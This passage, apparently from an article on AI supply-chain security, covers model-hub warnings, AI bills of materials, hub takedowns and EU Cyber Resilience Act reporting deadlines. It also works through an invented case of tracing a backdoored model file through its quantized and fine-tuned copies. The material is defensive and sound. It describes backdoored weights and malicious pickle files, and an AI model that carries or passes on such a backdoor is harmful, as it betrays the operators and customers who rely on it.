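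Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting the warning in Hugging Face's download function, which many frameworks use. A programmer who requested a flagged model would then see the warning at once, much as Dependabot warns about a bad package. This improvement would take little work, but it wouldn't help operators who had downloaded the model before anyone flagged it.

### Bills of materials for AI

To find a model that is already in use, an operator needs a list of what it runs. The two main formats for these lists, called bills of materials, are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both now have fields for models and datasets as well as software.

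*TAIBOM* (2025) compares how well CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards handle a newly discovered flaw. CycloneDX can attach detailed information about a flaw to a component, and SPDX can link a component to its CVE entry, but neither connects the flaw to the models trained or run with that component. Suppose a bug in a training library silently damaged the weights of every model trained with it. The bill of materials would identify the library, but somebody would still have to work out which models to retrain. Model cards don't help, because they have no place for CVE information.

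*TAIBOM* proposes separate records for the system that trained a model and the system that runs it. Each record points to the exact code, weights and configuration, which each have their own version and signature. TAIBOM's own developers compared it with the established formats in October 2025, and those formats may have improved since.

A bill of materials is also only as complete as the information upstream publishers provide. If the maker of a fine-tuned model doesn't name its base model, the operator can't list it.

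### When a hub disables a model

When Hugging Face disables a repository, new downloads fail but existing copies keep working. Hugging Face can't notify everyone who has a copy, because anyone can download most public models without an account, so it often has no contact details for them. Publishers who require people to request access do receive their contact details and could email them if something went wrong, but this helps only if the publisher is honest and still active. Operators therefore can't rely on either the publisher or Hugging Face to warn them.

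An internal registry makes a takedown easier to miss because production servers don't download from the hub, so nothing fails when a repository disappears. The pipeline should check every day whether each repository it has used still exists on the hub and whether its security label has changed. If a repository is missing, somebody should find out why, though the publisher may have renamed or deleted it for ordinary reasons.

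### Tracing one bad file

Suppose the maker of the broadband chatbot's model discovers a backdoor in one of its releases. It publishes a notice with the hash of the affected weights, 7d58…, and recommends a corrected release. (The hashes and the services here are invented.)

The operator searches its production servers for 7d58… and finds nothing, because it serves only quantized copies. The registry contains the file, however, and the build records show what the operator made from it:

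| File | Hash | Made from | Where it runs | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's 16-bit weights | 7d58… | Downloaded | Nowhere | Pipeline team |
| 4-bit copy | c19a… | 7d58… | Chatbot, both sites | Customer service |
| Version fine-tuned on complaints | 52fe… | 7d58… | Nowhere | Complaints team |
| 4-bit copy of that version | a03b… | 52fe… | Complaint sorter | Complaints team |

A short program can find these files. It starts a list with the bad hash, adds every file made from something on the list, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. The first pass adds c19a… and 52fe…, the second adds a03b…, and the third adds nothing. Four files are affected, and two of them are in service.

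The operator should treat all four as affected until tests show otherwise, since neither quantization nor fine-tuning reliably removes a backdoor. It can notify its customers with a VEX statement, setting the status first to "under investigation" and later to "affected" or "fixed".

Next, the operator needs replacements. The chatbot can return to the previous release if that release's build records don't lead back to 7d58… and it has no serious flaw of its own. The complaint sorter has no earlier version, so its owner has to switch it off until the complaints team has repeated the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and the result has passed every gate.

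The whole search takes minutes if the operator already has these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the operator ever download the bad file? | Source, commit and hash of every file in the registry |
| What did the operator make from it? | Inputs and output of every conversion, merge and fine-tuning run |
| Where has it run, and when? | Deployment log, including canary releases |
| Who can switch it off? | A named owner for each service |
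| What can replace it? | Earlier releases, with their build records and test reports |

Without them, somebody has to reconstruct the answers afterwards. An estimate of how many organisations the March LiteLLM release had exposed took months to appear.

The search would have failed if the complaints team had started from a stranger's fine-tuned model that didn't name its base. The operator can prevent this by refusing derivatives with no stated origin.

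If the bad file were a pickle with malicious code, its derivatives might be harmless, but the operator would have to suspect every machine that had opened the file, along with every password and key on it. The deployment log might not list all of these machines, because some may have converted or tested the model without ever serving a customer. The pipeline therefore also has to record where each job ran.

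### What European law requires

A few operators can expect a warning because the law requires one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of its other rules apply from December 11, 2027.

The reporting rules bind manufacturers, including those whose products were already on the market. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "all entities" must now report, which is broader than the law. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of legislation, sets these deadlines:

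| Event | Early warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| A severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice |

The first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared website. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* shows that the site is running and the agency upgraded it on November 4.

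These reports go to the authorities. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. The law sets no deadline in hours for informing users, but if the manufacturer doesn't do so in good time, the national team may inform them instead. The law also calls for the notice to be, "where appropriate", in a format that programs can process automatically, which would let an operator match it against its bill of materials.

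A flaw that nobody is exploiting doesn't trigger these deadlines. Manufacturers that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines don't apply until December 2027. Even then, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Open-source projects have lighter duties or none. The European Commission says the law doesn't cover free software if its makers don't earn money from it. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use is a "steward". Stewards will have to report some exploited flaws and severe incidents, but can't be fined. ENISA says these duties don't apply yet. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3* already advises projects on how to notify the authorities and their users.

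The malicious LiteLLM release of October 21 appeared six weeks after the reporting rules took effect. Putting malicious code on users' machines fits the law's description of a severe incident. However, the malware was in the free version, and the release for paying customers was clean. The Commission published non-binding guidance on such cases in July. According to the summary in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a company that offers both free and paid versions has only a steward's duties for the free one. On that reading, LiteLLM's makers may have had no duty under this law to warn users of the free version, unless the takeover of their release pipeline also counted as an incident affecting the paid product.

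It is less clear whether the law covers model weights. According to BCLP's *the cyber resilience acts obligations for open source software*, the law defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". An inference server clearly fits this definition. A safetensors file fits poorly because it contains no instructions, and a pickle file fits better because it can contain them. It would be odd if safetensors, the safer format, carried fewer legal duties. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the law interacts with the EU's AI Act.

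CyberMaterial's *open source community unprepared* reports on an OpenSSF survey in which 66% of respondents knew little or nothing about the law, and 41% of organisations hadn't determined whether it applied to them.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to keep a software bill of materials and handle flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they will have to report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix they have written. Upstream projects should then learn of flaws sooner, and their other users would benefit from the fixes.

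The broadband operator runs its chatbot on its own servers, and Orrick says the law generally doesn't cover software run remotely for users. That could change if the operator put the chatbot in an app that customers install, because the law covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for it. The operator might then have to report a severe incident in the chatbot within 24 hours, even though the maker of the free model it is built on might have no duty to tell the operator anything.
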